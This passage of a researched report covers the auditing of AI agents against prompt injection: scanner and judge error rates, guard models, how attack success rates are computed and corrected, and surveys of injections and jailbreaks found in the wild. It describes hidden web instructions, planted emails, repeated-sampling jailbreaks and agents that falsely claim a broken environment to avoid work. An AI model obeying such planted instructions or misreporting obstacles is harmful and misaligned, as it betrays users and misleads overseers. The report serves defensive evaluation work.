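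Faulty tools cause the opposite error. If the forwarding tool times out, nothing leaves the mailbox, and a scanner may record that the assistant resisted. An agent that is unwilling to continue may also claim that the environment is broken, as some did in the Cybench exercises. To tell these cases apart, the scanner needs the tool's actual response and some knowledge of how the tool should behave.

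A model's written reasoning may also be missing from the logs. In Santano's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied only a summary of its reasoning, and GPT-5.4 supplied none under the default settings. A scanner that looks for signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning would find none where the reasoning is missing, even if the model had worked out that it was being tested.

Long runs are also harder to scan. Agents often replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary to save space, a step called *compaction*. Suppose the email assistant reads the planted message, compacts its history and then forwards the contract. The summary may list the stranger's instruction as an ordinary to-do item. To a scanner that reads only the last part of the log, the agent would then appear to be doing what it was asked. Runs may also contain abandoned lines of work, including branches that an auditor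 model has rolled back, and an agent may delegate tasks to sub-agents with records of their own.

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool of the same name, built on Inspect Scout, that displays these events together on a timeline of an agent's activities, compactions, token use and sub-agents. A reader can follow each label back to the messages behind it, and facts taken directly from the record, such as a compaction, are kept separate from labels that a language model has assigned. The team tried the tool on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a research paper. The run produced 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and 79 sub-agent deployments accounted for 89% of them, so a scanner restricted to the main agent's conversation would have missed most of the work. But Transect's built-in scanner classifies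 sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they went on to do.

Mohl and colleagues measured how well scanners find faults of this kind. They studied faults in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, but audits can have the same faults. They wrote scanners for four of them, ran each with two models, and compared the results with human grades on logs from benchmarks that included hacking, coding and customer service. The figures below are adjusted for how they sampled the logs.

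| Flaw | GPT-5.4: flawed logs found | GPT-5.4: alarms correct | Sonnet 4.6: flawed logs found | Sonnet 4.6: alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Required answer format unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Tool failure | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Tool failure was the hardest to judge, partly because the scanners had no information about what the test designers intended. In CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, software packages are missing on purpose and the agent has to install them. The GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the missing packages as a fault. In a customer-service test, it also flagged an ordinary exchange about an order number as a leaked answer. The team had not used any conversations of that type while developing the scanners.

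The scanners were still useful for finding candidates. For example, they showed that agents in CORE-Bench could read a chart's labels in the plotting code without running the experiment. But the human graders in the final test could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their grades towards it. The tool-failure figures are also based on only ten confirmed cases.

The study also calculates how many logs the scanner must pass without an alarm before an auditor can rule out a common flaw. If the flaw appears in a share p of logs and the scanner finds a share s of the flawed ones, the chance that n independent logs raise no alarm is (1 − ps)ⁿ. With p at 5% and s at 50%, this chance drops below 5% at 119 logs. If s is 80%, 74 logs are enough. Repeated runs of one attack are not independent, so 119 runs of the same planted message would be much weaker evidence than one run each of 119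 different messages.

### Panels of judges

Auditors can also have several judges review the same log. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three language models to judge each answer and a fourth to decide when they disagreed. It began with 45 prompts, which an attacker model altered until a small target model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a wrong answer. The three judges agreed on all 15 reasoning prompts, but disagreed on two of the 15 tool-use prompts and five of the 15 instruction-following prompts, such as a request for exactly three sentences together with a detailed explanation.

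Any two of the judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the answers, but each judge marked about 90% to 97% of answers as "fail", so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), corrects for this. Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge marked answers at random at its usual rate. For one pair, Pₒ was 0.867 and Pₑ was 0.873, so kappa was about −0.05, no better than chance. The study is small, and these percentages fit its 30-prompt pilot better than the full set of 45, so they are only a rough guide.

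Khandelwal's design sends a log to the fourth judge only when the first three disagree, so an error that all three share goes unchecked. Pilditch and colleagues note more generally that agreement between judges is evidence of reliability but does not establish that a label is correct. To establish correctness, an auditor needs a trusted human label or a fact about the system that does not depend on anyone's reading of the log.

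### Testing scanners on generated attacks

Generated attacks can supply such facts. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring a scanner's sensitivity well takes about 100 confirmed cases. If one log in ten contains a case, people have to read about 1,000 logs to find that many. The auditor of the email assistant can avoid most of this reading because he planted the attacks himself. As in AgentDojo, a program can label every log without interpreting it, here by checking whether the contract is in the mock outbox. This check covers only the damage that the auditor anticipated, but it detects that damage more reliably than any judge.

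However, a scanner developed on such logs may rely on recurring patterns in the attacker model's output, such as the word "invisible" in the Gopher attacks. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) provide a detailed test in *AgentRedBench*. They work at StackOne Technologies and built both the benchmark and the scanner that did best on it. The benchmark has 215 scenarios in mock versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each run, an attacker model writes a new message that exploits a gap in the user's instructions, for example by supplying a false recipient when the user has not named one.

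The scanners in this test are *guards*, which inspect what a tool returns before the agent reads it. Dingeto and Leeney trained their own guard, AgentRedGuard, on 660 tool responses that contained attacks and 3,070 that did not. They left four services out of the training and tested five guards on 133 attacks from those services. Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2 flagged none. WildGuard flagged two, and a guard from Protect AI flagged 13 but also flagged 15 of 110 harmless responses. AgentRedGuard flagged 132 attacks and none of the harmless responses.

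The two zeros show how badly a guard can do on material unlike its training data, since none of the four existing guards had been trained on attacks hidden in tool responses. AgentRedGuard's near-perfect score needs similar caution, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attacks for both its training and this test. It missed one attack in 133 from those two models, but 14.5% of the attacks from GPT-5.4-mini and 10.0% of those from Gemini 3 Flash.

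Dingeto and Leeney also trained three versions of the guard, each with one type of attack left out of its training data. These versions detected 87.0% of the held-out attacks that slipped a link into the agent's reply, 88.6% of those that changed the content of a message and 81.7% of those that changed its recipient. The guard's training therefore carried over to new attackers and new types of attack. That may be true only within the benchmark, because all the attackers used the same mock services and scenarios written in the same way. Dingeto and Leeney note that the attacks share surface features, including audit-style markers and governance footers. Genuine business email also contains such notices, and real attackers do not need to use them. The study did not test the guard on real attack traffic.

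An earlier version of the guard, which read the user's request along with the tool's response, found every attack without a false alarm. But it had partly learned to recognise whether a request came from the attack set or the harmless set. When Dingeto and Leeney swapped the requests, it flagged 80% of harmless responses paired with requests from the attack set, but only 60% of real attacks paired with requests from the harmless set. After they corrected the training data, the guard ignored the request altogether.

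Researchers in network security have met the same problem. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection programs for DARPA, the American military's research agency, by staging attacks within simulated network traffic from an Air Force base. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had not shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, then compared the data with traffic from a university server and found that the simulation had left traces that distinguished attacks from harmless traffic. One field in each packet, a counter that limits how far the packet can travel, took the values 126 and 253 only in hostile traffic, while most harmless packets had 127 or 254. A program could therefore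 catch those attacks by checking this counter, even though its value had nothing to do with the intrusion.

Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulated data and retested five detection methods. The methods found fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons. An auditor of the email assistant could similarly plant attacks among real messages from customers who have agreed to it. A scanner could then no longer find the attacks by recognising a mock mailbox, although it could still recognise the style of the model that wrote them.

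## How scanned logs become attack success rates

Once the scanners have given every run a verdict, the auditor of the email assistant divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of runs to get an attack success rate. The company will want to compare it with last year's rate or a competitor's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often doesn't support such comparisons. They take most of their examples from published jailbreak studies.

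### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker would reach a goal drawn from some wider population of goals. Medical trials produce the same kind of estimate. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment, doctors use those percentages to estimate survival among future patients.

The threat model defines that probability. For Chouldechova and colleagues it consists of a success criterion, which determines whether a given reply counts as misbehaviour; a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want and how often; and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. If the attacker has one attempt, the quantity is

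α = P(s(L(G), G) = 1),

where G is a goal drawn from the distribution, L(G) is the system's reply, and s is the success criterion, which equals 1 for misbehaviour. The auditor cannot observe α. He has a list of test goals in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criterion.

Two success rates are comparable only if the quantities behind them are comparable and both are measured accurately. A drug trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail the first condition, and enrolling more patients would not help. An intelligence test in a language that some of the children don't speak would fail the second, because it would not measure those children's intelligence accurately.

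Rankings of different harms often compare unlike quantities. A system may comply with 80% of prompts about adult content and 30% of prompts about crime only because the adult-content prompts were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The ranking would make sense if both sets of prompts matched what users send, but it would then describe typical use rather than an inherent weakness.

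### How many attempts count

Success rates usually count goals rather than attacks, so an auditor who tries several attacks per goal needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose he tries the same five attack messages on each of 100 goals, and one message succeeds on 20 goals while the other four succeed on ten each, with no overlap. From the same 500 logs, he could report a success rate of 12% across all attempts, 20% of goals for the best single message, or 60% of goals for at least one success in five tries.

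| Rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 60 of 500 | 12% |
| Best single message | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| At least one of the five messages succeeds | 60 of 100 | 60% |

The 20% is probably too high for new goals, because the auditor picked the best message after seeing the results. Published studies name these rules inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for both the second and third rules.

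If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 0.98. Huang and colleagues made 392 attempts per goal with one of the two attacks they compared on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. This attack, their own, left the prompt unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model selects words. They generated eight replies under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The success rate was 89%. The other attack spent 500 steps optimising a string of characters to add to the prompt, but then generated only one reply per goal, and its success rate was 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their own attack was more effective, although it had 392 times as many attempts at each goal.

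Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the part of the experiment that varied the settings, drawing 49 replies for each prompt under each setting. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random), but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature.

Very different sets of prompts can have the same average success rate of 20%. If one prompt in five always succeeds and the others never do, 49 attempts per prompt will succeed on only 20% of prompts, the same as one attempt. But if every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, 49 attempts per prompt will almost certainly succeed at least once on all of them. Higher randomness moved the model towards the second case by giving many prompts that would otherwise always fail a small chance of success.

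Repeating a plain request can therefore score as high as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per goal. Their best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, and current models may behave differently. The experiment still shows that a new attack with K attempts has to beat K repetitions of the plain request before anyone can credit its design.

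K should match the number of attempts the threat model allows. In the audit of the email assistant, the stranger can send one message, so the single-attempt rate applies. If a later audit allowed him ten messages, the attack success rate would be 40% even if the assistant still failed on 5% of individual messages. A reported rise from 5% to 30% could therefore mean that the assistant had improved. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it may underestimate the success rate of an attacker who learns from each refusal.

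Readers can recalculate a rate under another rule only if the auditor has kept a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

### Which goals and answers should count

A test can also include goals that an attacker can achieve without a jailbreak. The 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31% of them and Vicuna 7B answered 52%. For some categories the figure was as high as 94%. One of the adult-content prompts asked for tips on using dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

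Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on prompts about political activities, "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition". Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in this category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Most of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material for different groups of voters, without giving the details it would need. Because so few of the prompts clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, the reported success rates are weak evidence of whether the models followed it.

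Even when the goal is harmful, the answer may be useless. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if the reply is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to act on. Its scanner, SEAV, splits a reply into steps, checks each one against web search results, identifies which steps depend on others, and scores how well someone could follow the procedure on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.25 counts as a success.

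Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to multi-step replies that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Labelled successes checked | Rejected by SEAV |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0% |

These are disagreements between SEAV and the original labels, and nobody independently checked which was right. SEAV also makes plenty of mistakes. In a test on 154 replies in which models gave a deliberately false answer instead of refusing, it wrongly counted 42.2% as successful jailbreaks. The five other judging methods did worse, at 57% to 96%. SEAV's figure fell to 18.2% when the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash, with GLM-5, so the result depends heavily on the model. SEAV is also expensive, at about $200 per 1,000 replies.

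Whether a false answer should count as a successful attack depends on the purpose of the audit. A recipe that doesn't work is a failed attack if the company wants to know how much practical help its model gives to criminals, but a successful one if the company wants to know whether the model follows its rules, because any answer breaks them. Wu and colleagues accept that for some subjects, such as chemical weapons, any reply other than a refusal should count as a failure by the model. Auditors can report both rates from the same logs, as long as they label each one.

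### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the auditor has chosen suitable goals and a clear criterion. The judge will still misread some logs. Its true positive rate (TPR), another name for sensitivity, is the share of real successes it recognises. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes. The expected success rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

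Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the logs from each. Yet the expected measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, but 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, so that it misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

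Published results include reversed rankings that may have this cause. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave a lower success rate for Claude Haiku (24%) than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40%), while a judge based on ChatGPT gave a higher one for Haiku (64%) than for Sonnet (36%). The attack method can also affect the judge's accuracy, because some attacks make the target produce nonsense, which judges sometimes mistake for compliance. Huang and colleagues found that their judge had flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker.

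If the auditor knows the two error rates, he can solve the equation for α:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With an observed rate of 30%, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, α is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the form above for failure rates and notes that it assumes the judge is better than random guessing.

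Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate α is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when α is above it. For the judge in the example, this threshold is 50%. A perfectly safe system would score 10% instead of 0%, and a system that always failed would score 90% instead of 100%.

The auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

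[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where r is the observed rate in n logs, and people have labelled m₀ failed attacks and m₁ successful ones. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 independent logs and 100 labels of each kind. The 95% interval around the corrected 25% runs from about 18% to 32%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval of 27% to 33% around the raw figure, which is narrower but doesn't even include the corrected estimate. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the 200 human labels, so running more attacks would add little. Labelling more logs of failed attacks would help most.

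Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that an auditor who saves work by measuring the judge's errors on one model and applying them to others can make a comparison worse than no correction would. In the example of the two equally safe systems, applying the first system's error rates to the second would raise the second's rate from 60% to 73%, widening the false gap between them from 14 percentage points to 23. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates, and more so when the judge is poor.

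Fiedler tested this by having judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one comparison, applying shared error rates to both models produced a confident but wrong estimate of which was better. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for every model and reporting the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend the same kind of breakdown by both target system and attack method.

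### Why precision falls in real traffic

A scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, falls when attacks are rare. Suppose a scanner has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. If 30% of the logs in an audit contain a successful attack, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one log in 10,000 contains one, as might happen after launch, about 0.45% are correct, or one alarm in 223.

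In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about programs that detect break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a program flagged all 20 of those records and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms long before the false alarm rate got that high. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear idea of how low the rate needs to be.

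The calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a log contains a successful attack by TPR / FPR, which is 45 for the scanner above. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become 45 to 9,999, a precision of about 0.45%. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would increase the precision only to about 0.50%. To make half the alarms correct, the auditor would have to cut the FPR from 2% to about 0.009%.

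Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated the same effect for scanners that look for prompt injections. Their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on its test set, but its precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack and 7% when one in 1,000 was. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which also studies injection detectors, therefore reports how many attacks each one catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Even that standard is lenient when attacks are rare, because a detector that met it and caught every attack would have a precision of about 1% if one input in 10,000 were an attack.

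A scanner's precision changes with the base rate, but the ranking of scanners by precision does not. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of programs that check citations, notes that this ranking depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR. The ranking found in a test therefore applies to live use only if both rates stay the same, and the FPR in particular may not. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. They had chosen these prompts to be difficult, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic. But when they trained the detector on 419 more harmless examples that they had curated themselves, its FPR fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar curated prompts and only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. A scanner can thus raise few false alarms on an auditor's harmless messages and still raise many on customers'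 mail.

Better judge models may not solve the problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested language models as judges of covert manipulation, such as undisclosed advertising in a chatbot's advice. The manipulation was deliberately obvious and confined to a single reply. Even so, the paper found that rare cases are either missed or lost among false alarms unless the false positive rate is extremely low, and that using larger models or reasoning models did not fix this.

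The correction for judge errors doesn't fix the estimate either. The scanner above would flag 2.000% of live logs if none contained a successful attack, and 2.009% if one in 10,000 did. To tell these apart, the auditor would have to know the FPR to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, which would take millions of labelled harmless logs.

Scanning fewer logs improves precision if they are chosen so that attacks are more common among them. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. The email company could scan only the sessions in which the assistant writes to a new address. If those make up 1% of all sessions but contain every leak, the base rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and precision rises from 0.45% to 31%. The same study advises stating the assumed base rate and giving precision for a range of plausible base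 rates, because the true rate is usually unknown.

### Sampling error

A measured rate can also be wrong by chance, because the auditor has seen only some of the possible runs. This matters most when the auditor has found no successful attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n. After 1,000 runs with no successes, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. If the company expects 10,000 similar attacks a year, a rate at that limit would still mean about 30 successful attacks. If the judge detects only 90% of successes, the limit rises to about 0.33%.

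Runs from the same seed instruction are rarely independent. Statisticians measure how alike they are with the within-seed correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs from one seed are no more alike than runs from different seeds, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m runs per seed, n logs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 1,000 logs come from 50 seeds with 20 runs each, and ρ is 0.3. The divisor is 6.7, so the logs are worth about 149 independent ones. If all of them are clean, the upper limit is about 2%, not 0.3%. For a measured rate of 30%, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to more than 7.

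Running the same seeds more times adds little. With 10,000 runs of the 50 seeds instead of 1,000, the logs would be worth about 165 independent ones, and no number of runs could raise that above 167. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 200 seeds would make them worth about 455. In the first release of Petri, each target's 555 logs came from 111 seeds. If the correlation there was also 0.3, those logs were worth about 252 independent ones.

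The auditor can estimate the effect from his own results by resampling whole seeds. He draws 50 seeds at random from the 50, allowing repeats, takes all the logs from each, recalculates the rate, and does this thousands of times. The spread of these rates shows the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers in place of seeds. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew 82 papers, varied the judge's error rates within their uncertainty, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The resulting interval reflects both chance differences between papers and uncertainty about the judge. Resampling fails when there are no successes, because every new sample also contains none, and the auditor then has to assume a value for ρ.

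These intervals describe what would happen with more seeds of the same kind, from the same author or generator, so they don't account for a poor choice of goals. An auditor who wants a rate for a different mix of attacks has to know the real mix and reweight the results to match it.

### Finding failures without a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues concede that much red teaming does not need to measure attack success rates. It often serves as an "existence proof" that a system can misbehave in a way nobody had considered. In 2024 Anthropic described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can precede automated, quantitative tests.

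A judge too unreliable for estimating a success rate may still be good enough for finding individual failures. Suppose a judge with an FPR of 10% flags 100 of the auditor's 1,000 logs. All 100 flags could be false positives, so the auditor may report a 10% success rate when the true rate is zero. But if he reads the 100 logs and finds the contract in the outbox in one of them, the company has a leak to fix, whatever the true rate is.

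## What attacks recorded in the wild look like

In the audit of the email assistant, a model wrote the attack, and the auditor chose its goal and put it where the assistant would read it. People who attack AI systems for their own purposes leave records: instructions planted on web pages, conversations in which users try to persuade a chatbot to break its rules, and accounts that AI companies have banned. These attacks differ from generated ones in their goals, placement, wording, persistence and success, although each way of collecting them over-represents some kinds of attack.

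### Where the records come from

The public web is the easiest place to look for recorded attacks. *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes Google's search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each. The team first searched for well-known phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote such phrases. The team then used a language model to classify each passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results. Google describes the kinds of attack it found but doesn't say how many.

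For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected servers directly. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as instructions meant for an AI system, partly by grouping similar cases and partly by reading them one by one. In the Common Crawl data, 9,676 pages contained at least one such instruction, or about one page in 124,000.

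Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, works from data that the company's security systems collect. Its report *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes twelve cases in detail and gives percentages for the whole collection, but no totals.

The best-known public source of real jailbreaks is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers let people use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free, without an account, if they agreed to have their conversations collected and released. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

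AI companies can see much more of their own traffic but publish only selected findings. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all identified by its automated safeguards and investigators. It extracted 13,873 separate actions from summaries of the accounts' activity.

### Goals

Most people who plant instructions on web pages want to disrupt, deter or influence AI readers, and few try to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by apparent goal, and some instructions had more than one.

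| Apparent goal | Instructions | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions are requests for random numbers, repeated nonsense or very long output. Site owners may test for AI visitors by instructing them to include a certain word in a form or forum post.

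Google saw a similar mixture. It found pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI readers away, including one that led them to a page of endless text. It found only a few attempts to steal data and several to delete files. Most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

AgentDojo's planted tasks, such as moving money or sending calendar entries to an outsider, therefore have goals that are rare on the public web. Rare goals may still deserve most of the testing, because one stolen contract could harm the email company more than a thousand spoiled summaries would.

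Unit 42 recorded more serious attempts than Khodayari and colleagues did. The most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of the attacks sought to destroy data and 9.5% to get past an AI content moderator. Some pages told a visiting agent to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a payment account. Khodayari and colleagues classified only 157 instructions, about 1%, as attempts to make an AI system run harmful commands. A security company's telemetry probably contains more hostile pages than a general archive.

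The recorded goals of chatbot users also vary with who keeps the record. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages in WildChat as toxic. One of the two, OpenAI's moderation tool, labelled as sexual 88.5% of the messages it flagged. Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, 67.3% were used to write malware and other offensive tools, the most common use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). An auditor who took test goals from one of these records would therefore test mainly for erotica or mainly for malware, depending on the record.

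### Place of delivery

The auditor of the email assistant put his instruction in the body of a message. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found about half of the instructions in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page. Others were in code comments, metadata and structured data for search engines. About 70% of all the instructions were in places that a browser never displays. The rest were in ordinary page elements, but their writers had hidden most of those the team could still find, for example by matching the text colour to the background. Of the 15,387 instructions, only 236 were visible to a human reader.

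Unit 42 got a very different result, with visible text the most common delivery method in its telemetry, at 37.8%. The two teams used different sources and categories, and it is hard to tell how reliable Unit 42's percentages are without its totals.

The people who planted the instructions also differ from the attacker in the email audit. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites, mostly addressing any AI system that read the page. Another 17.6% were in material that others had published on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user comments. AgentDojo and the email audit test situations like the last two, in which an outsider inserts text into a place that the user has reason to trust.

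### Wording

Recorded instructions are repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped theirs into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of all instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one host, so one site owner's choice can produce hundreds of instances. Almost all of the instructions (99%) explicitly told the model to abandon its task and do something else.

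Attack-writing models, such as those used for AgentRedBench, produce more tailored text than most attacks recorded in the wild. The closest recorded match is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, using invisible characters, encodings, several languages and text assembled only after the page loaded. Such effort was unusual. Social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, made up 85.2% of the methods Unit 42 recorded for getting past a model's safeguards.

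Chatbot users also copy jailbreaks from one another. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Users sent the seven most prominent ones 9,845 times in total.

The copied prompts can be elaborate. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to list the tactics in 16,854 jailbreaks from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, such as adding a content warning or presenting a harmful request as a joke. It found an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt, compared with 4.6 and 4.7 for prompts generated by the automated attack methods PAIR and TAP. But the sample included only user prompts that drew a harmful reply from a lightly trained test model, which excluded weaker attempts and probably raised the average.

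Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They drew about 104,000 conversations from a pool of 2.2 million, which included WildChat and two red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. The differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons and small in the other three. They infer that there is a practical limit to how complex human jailbreaks become.

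Their definition of a jailbreak weakens that inference. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rated both the user and the chatbot as toxic, whatever the user intended. This definition would include an exchange of insults but might miss a polite request for malware. The study therefore describes toxic conversations better than it does deliberate attempts to defeat a model's rules.

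### Persistence

Most of the recorded web instructions are fixed strings, whereas attacker models such as TAP revise their prompts. The people who write the web instructions usually cannot see what a visiting model did with them.

The instructions in these web pages stay in place for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction. An audit typically makes thousands of attempts on one target, but one such page can expose thousands of visiting models to the same attempt, so even a very low success rate per visit could produce many successes.

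In WildChat, 211 users sent the most common jailbreak 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. The repetition may reflect regular use more than a search for weaknesses, since someone whose prompt works has little reason to write a new one.

The attackers in company threat reports pursue longer projects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. One of these operations, according to the security news site CyberScoop, was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. A single conversation is only one step in a campaign of that size. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's earlier analysis averaged about 17 recorded actions each.

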